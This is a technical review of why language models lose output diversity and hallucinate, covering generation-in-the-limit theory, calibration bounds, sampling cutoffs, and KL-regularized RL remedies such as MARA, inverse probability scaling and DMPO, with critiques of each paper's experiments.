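The theorem depends on the assumption that the learner sees only valid strings. Gold had already shown that a learner can identify the target in any countable collection if it also sees invalid strings labelled as such. Kalavasis and colleagues use this result to construct a method of generation that is both consistent and broad. In the whole-number game, the learner assumes the target is the full set until it sees a number marked as invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that feedback in post-training may be crucial for reducing hallucination while limiting mode collapse.

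The theorem is a poor explanation of the collapse that developers see, which appears mainly after pretraining, when the theorem's premise no longer holds. Pretraining matches the premise fairly well because the model learns from human-written text without labelled errors. Later training adds preference judgements and automatic checkers, which provide information about bad outputs, although only for the outputs they cover.

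### How much breadth must go

Asking whether anything is missing is less useful than asking how much. One measure lists the strings of K in a fixed order, such as by importance, and takes the share of the first n that the learner ever outputs. The lower asymptotic density is the value that this share stays at or above, apart from vanishing differences, as n grows:

lower density = lim inf (n → ∞) |outputs ∩ first n strings of K| / n.

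*Density Measures for Language Generation* gave an algorithm that eventually produces only valid strings and keeps this density above a fixed positive constant for every countable collection. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) gives that constant as 1/8 and explains why no algorithm can guarantee more than 1/2. The learner gets no credit for strings that the adversary shows first, and an adversary who shows one string per turn can show about half of the language's strings before the learner does.

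Kleinberg and Wei report that an algorithm now reaches a breadth of 1/2 for every countable collection. Turn-taking sets this limit, not uncertainty about validity, because a learner that knew K from the start would face the same ceiling. If the learner may output C strings per turn, the ceiling rises to C/(C + 1), or 90% for nine strings. Requiring validity therefore does not reduce breadth by this measure, and *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) calls the two always compatible when breadth is an average over a ranking.

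A generator can have high average coverage and still leave large local gaps. Suppose it skips one string after position 10 in the list, two after position 100, three after position 1,000 and so on. The skipped share of the whole list tends to zero, but the gaps grow without limit. Kleinberg and Wei call such a region a sparse hole and treat it as a local form of mode collapse, as when a model covers most subjects well but neglects one topic or style. They measure it with lower Banach density, which takes the worst coverage over all sufficiently large regions.

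Breadth and validity conflict under this stricter measure. Even when the strings lie along a single line, the best guarantee can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, depending on the collection and the target. It can fall below 1/2 because candidate languages can form nested chains. Some strings become safe to output only after the adversary has ruled out a smaller language, so a chain divides K into layers that become safe at different times. The adversary can take the first string in each layer, which leaves the learner at most half the layer, rounded down. The learner can therefore get 50 of 100 consecutive strings if they all lie in one layer, 40 if they are split into 20 layers of five, and none if each string is its own layer.

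Many collections avoid the problem. If the candidates crowd around one another only to a finite depth (finite Cantor–Bendixson rank), the best local density is again 1/2. This holds for the whole-number game, so a valid learner can cover every region as well as one that knew the answer in advance, even though the impossibility theorem applies to the game in full.

Language models represent text as points in a space of many dimensions, where Kleinberg and Wei find a different kind of trade-off. The strategy that guarantees the best coverage for one possible target may necessarily do worse for another, so a designer has to decide which targets matter most. But part of the difficulty is geometric, because without a condition that excludes large, nearly empty boxes, the guaranteed density can be zero even when the learner knows the target.

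### Allowing some errors

Deployed models never stop making mistakes, so *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) allows the learner to err forever, as long as the long-run share of turns with errors is at most β. This doesn't help with countable collections, because the learner can already reach density 1/2 with finitely many errors. The new results concern uncountable collections, which are too large to put in a numbered list.

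For every error rate β above 0 and every density α from 0 to 1/2, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection that a learner can generate with error rate β and density α. A lower error rate is impossible even at density 0, and a higher density is impossible at any error rate. Validity and breadth are therefore both limited in these collections, but a learner cannot trade one for the other.

They also noticed that a learner can err on few turns even though many of its distinct outputs are wrong, if it repeats its correct strings often and its wrong ones rarely. They therefore proved a second set of results for learners that are not allowed to repeat strings, and found the same pattern of separate limits.

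It is unclear whether any practical task resembles these constructions. There are only countably many computer programs, so all the languages that programs can recognise fit into one countable collection, for which a learner with unlimited computing power can reach density 1/2 and eventually stop making errors. Kalavasis and colleagues also asked how much of the target's probability a generator must miss, for a fixed collection, if it may hallucinate at a given rate. The results leave this question open because density counts strings and ignores their probabilities. Density also doesn't measure how evenly a generator spreads its own probability, and mode collapse is a loss of that evenness.

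### Calibration and rarely seen facts

A bound that does use probabilities comes from Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They consider arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as that a certain person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. The training documents are independent samples of real text, each with at most one such fact and no errors. A model is calibrated if the statements that it generates with probability z have an average probability of z in real text. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training documents,

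hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n.

Here n is the number of documents, and the monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n.

The argument starts from the Good–Turing estimate, which says that the share of samples seen exactly once gives a good estimate of the chance that the next sample will be new. If half the lunches in the data appear once, about half of future lunch reports will describe lunches that are not in the data. A calibrated model must give unseen lunches about that much probability in total. But it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability falls on false reports.

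Suppose there are a million documents, half of which report a lunch that no other document mentions, and there are 100,000 plausible false reports for every true one. The last two terms are then 0.003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model would invent at least 49% of the lunches it reports.

The bound requires that no unseen statement be much more likely than the rest. If people had regular eating habits, for example, the bound would be weaker, because a model could learn the habits. Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about arithmetic, which follows rules, or about published articles, whose titles tend to appear many times. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of the bound, with a weaker assumption about the unseen facts, becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relation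 and found that effect sizes varied considerably with the model and the data, so it treats the relation as qualitative.

An assistant doesn't have to be calibrated in this sense. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable, and they note that post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. In the lunch example, suppose the other half-million documents describe 100,000 different lunches. The training data would then contain 600,000 different true reports, and a model that chose evenly among them would never be wrong. It would be very poorly calibrated, because it would give no probability to new lunches, but its output would be extremely varied and would leave out only the true reports it could not have learned from the training data.

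### The option of not answering

A model that doesn't know a fact can also decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models seldom do so because training and evaluation reward guessing. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. They propose changing how existing benchmarks score uncertainty.

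In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala suggests a score of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If an error loses c points, answering beats admitting uncertainty on average only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine.

Abstaining reduces errors but also discards valid answers. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system that abstains on every input never hallucinates, and it treats the remaining problem as a trade-off between errors and guaranteed coverage. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* gives the example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. Cutting the errors to 5% by abstaining means discarding 52% of its valid answers, or 39 of every 75, because the model's confidence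 is right on average but doesn't separate correct answers from mistakes well enough.

This trade-off limits how many questions a model answers, but not how many different answers it gives when it has learned many good ones, as with a request for a poem or the name of a city.

### Valid tokens out of order

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 nearly always chose Valparaíso, Chile, when asked to name a random city. They look for the cause in the model's next-token probabilities. Unlike the generation-in-the-limit theorems, their results use a definition of diversity that is sensitive to uneven probabilities. They treat all valid answers as equally good, ignore the probability of invalid ones, and divide the effective number of valid answers by the total number of valid answers. A model that gives only valid answers can in principle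 score the maximum of 1, so any trade-off must come from the model or the sampling method.

They define two kinds of calibration that a model can lack. A model has order calibration if it ranks every valid next token at least as high as every invalid one. It has shape calibration if it gives each token probability in proportion to the number of valid answers that begin with it. For a random US state, "New" should get 8%, since four of the fifty states begin with it, and "Ohio" should get 2%. Both kinds differ from the calibration in Kalai and Vempala's bound.

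The ranking of tokens by probability matters because common sampling methods cut off its tail. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches p, and min-p keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. If valid and invalid tokens are mixed in the ranking, a loose cutoff admits invalid tokens and a strict one discards valid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe each cutoff by its precision, the share of retained tokens that are valid, and its recall, the share of valid continuations that remain reachable.

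Their Theorem 4.2 shows how these losses build up over a long answer. Suppose that at m steps no cutoff can have high precision without losing a fixed share of the valid continuations. Then any cutoff rule that keeps the whole answer valid with high probability can reach only a share of the valid answers that shrinks exponentially with m. The proof works because precision and recall both multiply from step to step. High overall validity allows the rule to be imprecise at only a few of the hard steps, so it loses recall at all the others.

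For example, suppose an answer has 50 hard steps, and at each one a cutoff must either admit more than 1% invalid tokens or exclude 18% of the valid continuations. For 90% of whole answers to be valid, the cutoff can take the first option at no more than ten steps. It excludes 18% at each of the other 40, so it can reach only 0.82⁴⁰, or about 0.04%, of the valid answers. But the number of valid answers also grows exponentially with length. If there are 10²⁰ of them, 0.04% is still 4 × 10¹⁶.

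The theorem assumes that hard steps exist. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this assumption by forcing a model to use a particular next token, letting it finish the text by always taking the most likely token, and having Qwen3.5-35B judge the result. When Qwen3.5-35B itself wrote a story beginning with "In", the token at rank 208 produced the misspelling "Ineeded", while the tokens at ranks 507 and 35,007 produced good stories about an inebriated streetlamp and Darth Vader's castle. The probability ranking for a coding problem also mixed correct and incorrect programs. When they repeated the process over two and three consecutive tokens, the balance between precision and recall got worse at each step.

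Their experiments covered 14 models. Across the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models compared, overall order calibration improved slightly with size, but recall at a precision of 0.8 stayed low and did not rise steadily. This comparison averaged over only three prompts and positions, so it is weak evidence about scale.

Some of the measured disorder may also come from the judge's errors. The judge agreed with human labels about 81% of the time, and a judge that mislabelled a fifth of the tokens would make valid and invalid ones look mixed even if the model ranked them perfectly.

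To see how much variety cutoffs discard, the team built an oracle filter that sampled only from tokens already judged valid. The filter applied to the first two tokens of an answer, and the model then continued normally. For the other methods, they searched for the settings that gave the most diversity while keeping validity at 0.8 or higher.

| Sampling method | Embedding diversity (higher is more varied) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
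|---|---|---|
| Oracle filter | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No filter | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The oracle clearly improved variety of meaning on average, as measured by embeddings, though the spread around each score was between 0.11 and 0.15. Its lead over top-k was slight on Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the answers share. The oracle also drew evenly from about 1,000 valid tokens, so it corrected the shape of the distribution as well as the order, and order alone can't explain its lead. Still, two tokens were enough to produce more varied answers from an unchanged model.

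### What Theorem 5.2 assumes

Theorem 5.2 concerns the shape of the token distribution. It assumes that the model has perfect order calibration, ranking every valid token above every invalid one, and that token probabilities fall geometrically, each a fixed fraction of the one before. The only control is temperature, which changes that fraction. If the whole answer has a validity of at least 1 − ε, its diversity is at most e^(−m·c(ε)), where m is the number of steps with two or more valid tokens and c(ε) is positive. As ε approaches zero, c(ε) approaches ln 2, so in that limit each such step at least halves the diversity.

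Suppose there are two valid tokens, and the token at rank i, counting from zero, has probability (1 − q)qⁱ. The valid tokens, at ranks 0 and 1, have a total probability of (1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 1 − q², so a validity of 99% per step requires q = 0.1. The first token then has a probability of 0.90, the second has 0.09, and all the invalid tokens share 0.01. Among valid tokens, the split is 91% to 9%, which has an entropy of 0.305 nats. This corresponds to exp(0.305) = 1.36 effective tokens out of two, or a diversity of 68%.

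Over ten such steps there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 valid answers, and the diversities multiply:

| Split between the two valid tokens | Validity per step | Validity over ten steps | Diversity per step | Diversity over ten steps | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 90% | 35% | 87% | 24% | 248 |
| Geometric | 99% | 90% | 68% | 2% | 21 |
| Geometric | 99.9% | 99% | 57% | 0.4% | 4 |
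| Even | 99% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 1,024 |

In the geometric rows, diversity falls sharply as validity rises. The last row has the same validity as the second but loses no diversity. Its model gives each valid token a probability of 49.5% and splits the remaining 1% among the other tokens.

The difference comes from the single fraction q, which makes the gap between the first and second valid tokens in a geometric distribution as large as the gap between the second valid token and the first invalid one. Lowering the temperature to suppress errors therefore also suppresses the second valid token. If a model had learned an even split, with no gap between the valid tokens and a wide one below them, lowering the temperature would suppress errors and keep both valid tokens. The theorem therefore limits what a sampler can get from models with geometric distributions, but it doesn't show that training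 has to produce such distributions.

Current models seem to have roughly this shape. Banayeeanzade and colleagues fitted curves to next-token scores from several tasks and found that the scores fell steeply, and approximately geometrically, among the top tokens, then more slowly along a long tail. They describe the theorem as a simplified account of a mechanism, since real answers also vary in length and in the number of valid choices at each step.

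They then tested the mechanism on tasks with a known set of valid answers, so they didn't need a judge. In one task, the model had to produce a sequence of random digits, so every sequence of the right length was valid and equally good. They computed the exact probability of each sequence at different temperatures. With Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the trade-off between validity and diversity grew sharper as the sequences lengthened from two digits to four, as the theorem predicts. The trade-off was sharper still when the task also restricted the sum of the digits.

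A second kind of oracle separated the two failures. At each step it gave the sampler only the number of valid tokens, and the sampler kept that many from the top of the ranking. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked to name a random US state, this was enough to reach full validity and full diversity at a suitable temperature. The model had ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and ordinary cutoff rules failed only because they cut the ranking in the wrong place.

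Across four model families, the same oracle often came close to the ideal on unrestricted digits. It fell short when the digits had to meet a condition on their sum, because some invalid tokens ranked above valid ones. Naming a state is much simpler than writing a story, but the state-naming task shows that a model can separate right answers from wrong ones even when its distribution is badly uneven. Banayeeanzade and colleagues do not establish whether pretraining, instruction tuning or preference optimisation caused the unevenness.

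## The view that the training objective causes collapse

If a model can tell right answers from wrong ones but still favours a few of the right ones, its training objective may be at fault. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the preprint of the conference paper mentioned earlier, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider a model trained perfectly, with unlimited computing power, good data and no optimisation errors. They find that under common settings it would still put nearly all its probability on one region of good answers. On this view, collapse is the correct solution to the objective that developers set.

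### The best model under a KL penalty

Write π(y) for the trained model's probability of an answer y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's, and R(y) for the reward. With natural logarithms, the KL-penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))].

Now define a distribution G by

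G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective then becomes β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ G). Z doesn't depend on the trained model, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero. That happens when π equals G, which makes G the target distribution.

Z cancels when one compares two answers, so their odds in the target have a simple form:

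ln [G(y₁)/G(y₂)] = ln [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β.

The last term turns a linear difference in reward into an exponential difference in probability. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, their odds in the target depend only on the reward gap and β:

| β | Odds for a reward gap of 0.1 | Odds for a reward gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |
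| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 10⁴³ to 1 |
| 0.001 | 10⁴³ to 1 | 10⁴³⁴ to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value for β. At that setting, no user would ever see an answer that scored 0.1 below the best one. With a larger β, small differences in score take less probability away from good answers, but bad answers also keep more probability. In the team's simulation with 100 possible outputs, a low β produced collapse onto the best output, while a high β covered more of the good outputs and more of the poor ones. The table suggests that a middle value could work if the reward gap between good and bad answers is wide and the gaps among good answers are narrow.

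Correct answers usually earn equal rewards in RLVR, which makes the last term zero for any β. Two correct answers then keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. If the reference model gives one of them 50% and the other 2%, the first stays 25 times as likely. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change the ratio between the two correct ones.

This part of the argument explains less than the paper's title suggests. A target that keeps the reference model's proportions is no more uneven among correct answers than the reference model was. The same was true in the earlier example, where post-training only removed errors and the unevenness came from the base model. If a trained model is less even among correct answers than its reference model, then either those answers received unequal rewards or training didn't reach the optimum.

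Often the better answer is also the less familiar one. The two are then equally likely at only one value of β, the reward gap divided by the difference in log-probability under the reference model. In one of the team's simulations, the reference model gave a familiar answer a log-probability of −4.05 and a better one −5.95, and their rewards were 0.75 and 1. The two should therefore tie at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13, and the better answer did become the more likely one in the trained model as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. At β = 0.01, the better answer would be about ten billion times as likely as the familiar one.

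Adding an entropy bonus of strength η changes the target to one proportional to π_ref^(β/(β+η)) × exp(R/(β+η)), which reduces the influence of the reference model's probabilities. With η equal to β, odds of 25 to 1 between equally rewarded answers fall to 5 to 1, and with no KL penalty (β = 0) they become even. But without that penalty, only the reward makes sensible text more likely than gibberish. At η = 0.01, each correct answer is 10⁴³ times as likely as each wrong one, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ strings of 100 tokens, so gibberish would get nearly all the probability.

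*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same KL-penalised optimum but concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The exponential is always positive, so if the reference model gives every output some probability, the target does too, and the model can't become deterministic. The two papers reach opposite conclusions because they define collapse differently. Even at odds of 10⁴³ to 1, every output remains possible, just as ordinary language models technically have full breadth in Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem.

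### Rewriting the reward

The log-ratio formula also gives the rewards that would make two good answers equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues build their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), on this. For each batch of sampled answers, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Take a threshold τ, and count every answer with a reward of at least τ as good.
2. Among the good answers in the batch, find the one with the highest probability under the reference model. Call this the anchor, z.
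3. Replace the reward of each good answer y with R(z) + β[ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)].
4. Leave the rewards of the other answers unchanged.
5. Run the usual training update with the new rewards.

The third step pays a good answer a bonus for being less familiar than the anchor. Substituting the new reward into the formula for the target gives

π_ref(y) × exp(R(z)/β) × π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) = π_ref(z) exp(R(z)/β).

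The right-hand side doesn't contain y, so every good answer has the same probability in the target. The change in reward can be tiny. For the two correct answers with reference probabilities of 50% and 2%, the bonus at β = 0.01 is 0.01 × ln 25, or 0.032. Without the bonus, the target favors the first answer by 25 to 1. Raising the second answer's reward from 1 to 1.032 makes the two equally likely.

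With the usual KL penalty, MARA is equivalent to giving each good answer a reward of R(z) and treating its reference probability as equal to the anchor's. In effect, this relaxes the penalty for good but unusual answers.

It can only do this for answers the model samples, and it ignores every difference in quality above τ. It also equalises probability across strings rather than ideas, so if one idea has a thousand good phrasings and another has ten, the target gives the first a hundred times as much probability.

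### What MARA achieved

In the simplest test, the team asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. They trained the model with several values of β and several random seeds, and most runs learned to earn nearly the full reward. Without MARA, all but one run ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often and were just as accurate.

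The theory of the optimum doesn't fully explain the failures. Because 1 and 2 earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the starting model's odds between them. A run that produces only 1 has overshot the optimum, unless the starting odds were already extreme, and a run that settles on 2 has moved in the wrong direction.

In a more realistic test, the team used a learned reward to train Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They then sampled ten answers to each prompt in a separate set that researchers had chosen for testing variety, and scored them with a different reward model. The baselines were GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers per prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, and RLOO, a closely related method.

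| Model | Test reward | N-gram diversity | Embedding diversity | Distinct classes among ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The last two rows differ in the direction of the KL penalty, explained below. Both versions of MARA got higher reward on the test prompts than the baselines and produced more distinct classes of answer, up to 4.62 compared with 4.01 for the starting model. But their embedding diversity was 0.186 to 0.193, below the starting model's 0.220 and no better than GRPO's.

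Neither change is large compared with the uncertainty. If the models' errors are independent, the rise to 4.62 is less than two standard errors and the loss of embedding diversity is between two and three. The team's project page, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), describes MARA as improving diversity with no loss in quality. That description fits the count of distinct classes better than the embedding results. Qwen3-1.7B had also already been post-trained as a chat model, so the test can't show how much of a raw model's variety MARA would preserve.

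The remaining tests used a chemical language model, which generates molecules as strings of characters. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, resemblance to known drugs and ease of synthesis. Each method could call the reward function 10,000 times, and the main score was the number of different molecules whose reward exceeded a threshold. The baseline was REINVENT, an established method for molecular design.

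| Task | Reward threshold | REINVENT | MARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any synthesis route | 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 |
| Any synthesis route | 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 |
| Only amide-coupling reactions | 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 |
| Only amide-coupling reactions | 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 |

The gains are between 4% and 13%, but they depend on sigma, a parameter that weights the reward against the reference model much as 1/β does. The table uses a sigma of 128. At 256, REINVENT found more molecules than MARA in three of the four comparisons. The number of molecules with clearly different structures, a broader measure, did not consistently increase. It fell from 67 to 59 on the first task at the lower threshold.

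### How gradient ascent separates equal answers

The 1-or-2 experiment suggests that training itself can push equally good answers apart. Sinha, Elango and Liu offer a mechanism in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They reduce the problem to a model that picks one of several outcomes and receives a reward for it. Each outcome i has an adjustable score zᵢ, and its probability is

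pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zₖ).

The expected reward is J = Σ pᵢrᵢ. Its derivative with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ(rᵢ − J), so gradient ascent changes each score at that rate. The factor pᵢ appears because the model gets feedback on an outcome only as often as it produces it. Since ln(p₁/p₂) equals z₁ − z₂, the log-odds of two outcomes that both earn a reward of 1 change at the rate

(p₁ − p₂)(1 − J).

The more likely outcome therefore becomes even more likely. Since J is the same for every split, the drift comes from the path gradient ascent takes.

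When wrong answers earn nothing, 1 − J is simply the error rate, so the drift slows as the model improves and stops if errors disappear. Suppose there are two correct outcomes with probabilities of 30% and 20%, and one wrong outcome with 50%. Solving the equations gives the following path:

| Validity | Split between the two correct outcomes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% to 40% |
| 90% | 69% to 31% |
| 99% | 83% to 17% |
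| 99.9% | 93% to 7% |

By contrast, a KL-penalised optimum with the starting model as its reference would keep the split at 60 to 40 throughout. In this example, the model loses variety as it becomes more reliable, even though the objective doesn't require this, and the last small gains in validity come with a large loss of variety.

With equal rewards, the odds grow without limit, but only as a power of training time, not exponentially as the paper says. Once errors are rare, each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long as the last. The paper also describes the collapse as inevitable, and its abstract claims that the result holds whatever the optimisation algorithm. A natural-gradient update is a counterexample. Because it measures the size of a step by how far the distribution moves, it changes each score at the rate rᵢ − J, without the factor pᵢ, so equally rewarded outcomes keep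 the same odds relative to each other.

A KL penalty also opposes the drift, since the combined objective is highest when the two outcomes have their reference odds. Whether training reaches those odds depends on β and on how long it runs. Cui and colleagues' experiments used no KL penalty. Sampling noise can also push the odds in either direction, which might explain why some runs settled on the number 2. The mechanism is therefore a plausible addition to GX-Chen and colleagues' account. But a real language model has no separate score for each outcome, and training on one answer changes the probability of many others.

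### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha, Elango and Liu propose to cancel the factor pᵢ by dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome. The score of outcome i then changes at the rate

rᵢ − pᵢ Σ rₖ,

which is zero when pᵢ = rᵢ / Σ rₖ. The model settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Two outcomes with equal rewards end up equally likely wherever they started, because any lead that one has over the other shrinks.

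The method modifies GRPO. A program reduces each answer in a group to its outcome, then divides the answer's reward by the fraction of the group with that outcome. Suppose that six of eight answers give correct outcome A, one gives correct outcome B, and one is wrong. A's reward becomes 1/0.75 = 1.33, and B's becomes 1/0.125 = 8. A's reward is below the group's average of 2, so the update makes A less likely even though it is correct.

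Proportional sampling is safest when wrong answers earn nothing. If a thousand mediocre outcomes earn 0.1 each and five excellent ones earn 1 each, the mediocre ones get 95% of the probability. A developer can avoid this by making the reward steeper, but that brings back large differences in probability between answers of nearly equal quality.

The main test was HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems with several valid solutions, all of which the researchers can list in advance. They trained Gemma-3 4B, another small open model, with GRPO, with inverse probability scaling and with FlowRL, which also aims at a broad target distribution. The score was the share of valid solutions that appeared among the model's samples.

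| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a top view | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean rules that fit observations | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These effects are much larger than MARA's, but the tasks suit the method because a program can recognise valid solutions and duplicates. The score counts the valid solutions found, so it doesn't measure how many invalid answers came with them. The comparison also leaves out the untrained model, so it is unclear whether the method added coverage or only prevented a loss. Results on the causal task were sensitive to the settings. When the researchers capped the weight on rare outcomes by treating any frequency below 20% as 20%, the score was 43.9% with groups of 16 answers, 25.6% with 32 and 42.2% with 64.

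The method also did well on molecular design, where it raised the number of molecules with a reward above 0.80 from 5,695 to 7,371. On a version of the task restricted to amide coupling and similar reactions, it found 1,478 such molecules and REINVENT found about one. That difference is weak evidence about REINVENT in general, because REINVENT found more than 5,000 in a similar task run by GX-Chen and colleagues, which used a different protein and twice as many reward calls.

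In a small grid experiment, two destinations had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. The policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but later stopped reaching the one with 7 paths, even with an entropy bonus. With inverse probability scaling, the policy continued to reach both destinations but narrowed to a few of the paths to each.

### The direction of the KL divergence

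Other researchers attribute mode collapse to the direction in which training measures KL divergence. Reverse KL, KL(model ‖ target), penalizes a model for putting probability where the target has little. Forward KL, KL(target ‖ model), penalizes it for putting too little probability where the target has a lot. When fitting a single bell curve to a target with two separate peaks, minimizing reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL spreads it across both. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

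GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast depends on the bell curve being too simple to match the target. A flexible enough model can match both peaks exactly, which makes both divergences zero. If the target has only one peak, minimizing either divergence will not add a second.

They also analyse the forward penalty, which reverses the usual penalty towards the reference model. The target becomes β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to one. Answers with equal rewards still keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. In the 1-or-2 task, the forward penalty alone did not solve the problem either, and MARA improved variety with both penalties.

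The forward penalty softens the effect of small reward gaps. Suppose two answers each have a reference probability of 10%, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and all other answers earn 0. At β = 0.001, the better answer is about 1,000 times as likely as the other under the forward penalty's target, compared with about 10⁴³ times under the reverse penalty's. A user would still see collapse at 1,000 to 1, but the example shows that the type of penalty can greatly change the target.

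Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that GRPO implicitly minimises reverse KL and therefore reinforces the first good solution it finds. But their derivation suggests that the target distribution causes the collapse. They start from an objective with an entropy bonus of strength α, whose target is proportional to exp(R/α), and obtain ordinary reward maximisation by letting α shrink to zero. In that limit the target puts all its probability on the best answer, so a model that fit it perfectly by forward KL would do the same.

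Their remedy, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), adds a second term to the GRPO objective. For each group of eight sampled answers, the algorithm:

1. Computes a target share for each answer, proportional to exp(R/α).
2. Computes the model's share for each answer, proportional to the exponential of its average log-probability per token.
3. Penalises the average squared difference between the two sets of shares.

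The team meant this to approximate forward KL and chose squared error because it is numerically more stable. But squared error is the same in both directions, so the method can't show that the direction of the KL matters. The method also changes the target. The main experiments used α = 1/15, at which a reward gap of 0.1 gives odds of only 4.5 to 1.

Those odds apply to the shares, not to the probabilities of whole answers. The team claims that, with a strong enough matching term, the model would sample answers in proportion to exp(R/α). But if two 400-token answers have shares in the ratio 4.5 to 1, their average log-probabilities per token differ by about 1.5, so the model is about e⁶⁰⁰ times as likely to write the first as the second. The shares are a better guide to the probabilities of whole answers when the answers have equal rewards and lengths.

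The team tested DMPO on hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. They scored each solution by its quality relative to a conventional solver's, and gave invalid solutions zero. DMPO averaged 43.9% on the text version of the problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On the version with images, DMPO averaged 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. On six mathematics benchmarks, DMPO averaged 44.5% and GRPO 42.5%.

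The paper uses these scores, which measure quality, as indirect evidence of variety. With 16 attempts per problem, DMPO's score rose to 58.3% while GRPO's levelled off at 51.9%, which suggests that DMPO's attempts differed more from one another. But DMPO's token entropy was lower than GRPO's, another sign that token entropy is a poor measure of variety between whole solutions.

Two further results in *Beyond Mode Collapse* support the account based on the target. On the image problems, changing α from 1/15 to 1/20 made the target sharper and lowered the score from 43.1% to 38.2%, about the same as GRPO's, even though the form of the loss stayed the same. Without GRPO, the matching term scored 38.5%, so it doesn't work well by itself. The team's explanation is that GRPO drives the model towards high reward while the matching term keeps probability on several good answers.

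The direction of the KL penalty can still matter when training is imperfect. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025), which describes a different method with the same abbreviation, accepts that reverse KL has the same optimum in theory but argues that it tends to miss some peaks in practice. One possible reason is that training estimates reverse KL from the model's own samples, so an answer the model has stopped producing no longer contributes to the estimate. A forward penalty averages over the reference model's outputs, which still include that answer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, identify the reverse penalty as a primary cause of lost diversity in RLVR and report that forward KL and a symmetric alternative improve both pass@1 and pass@k.

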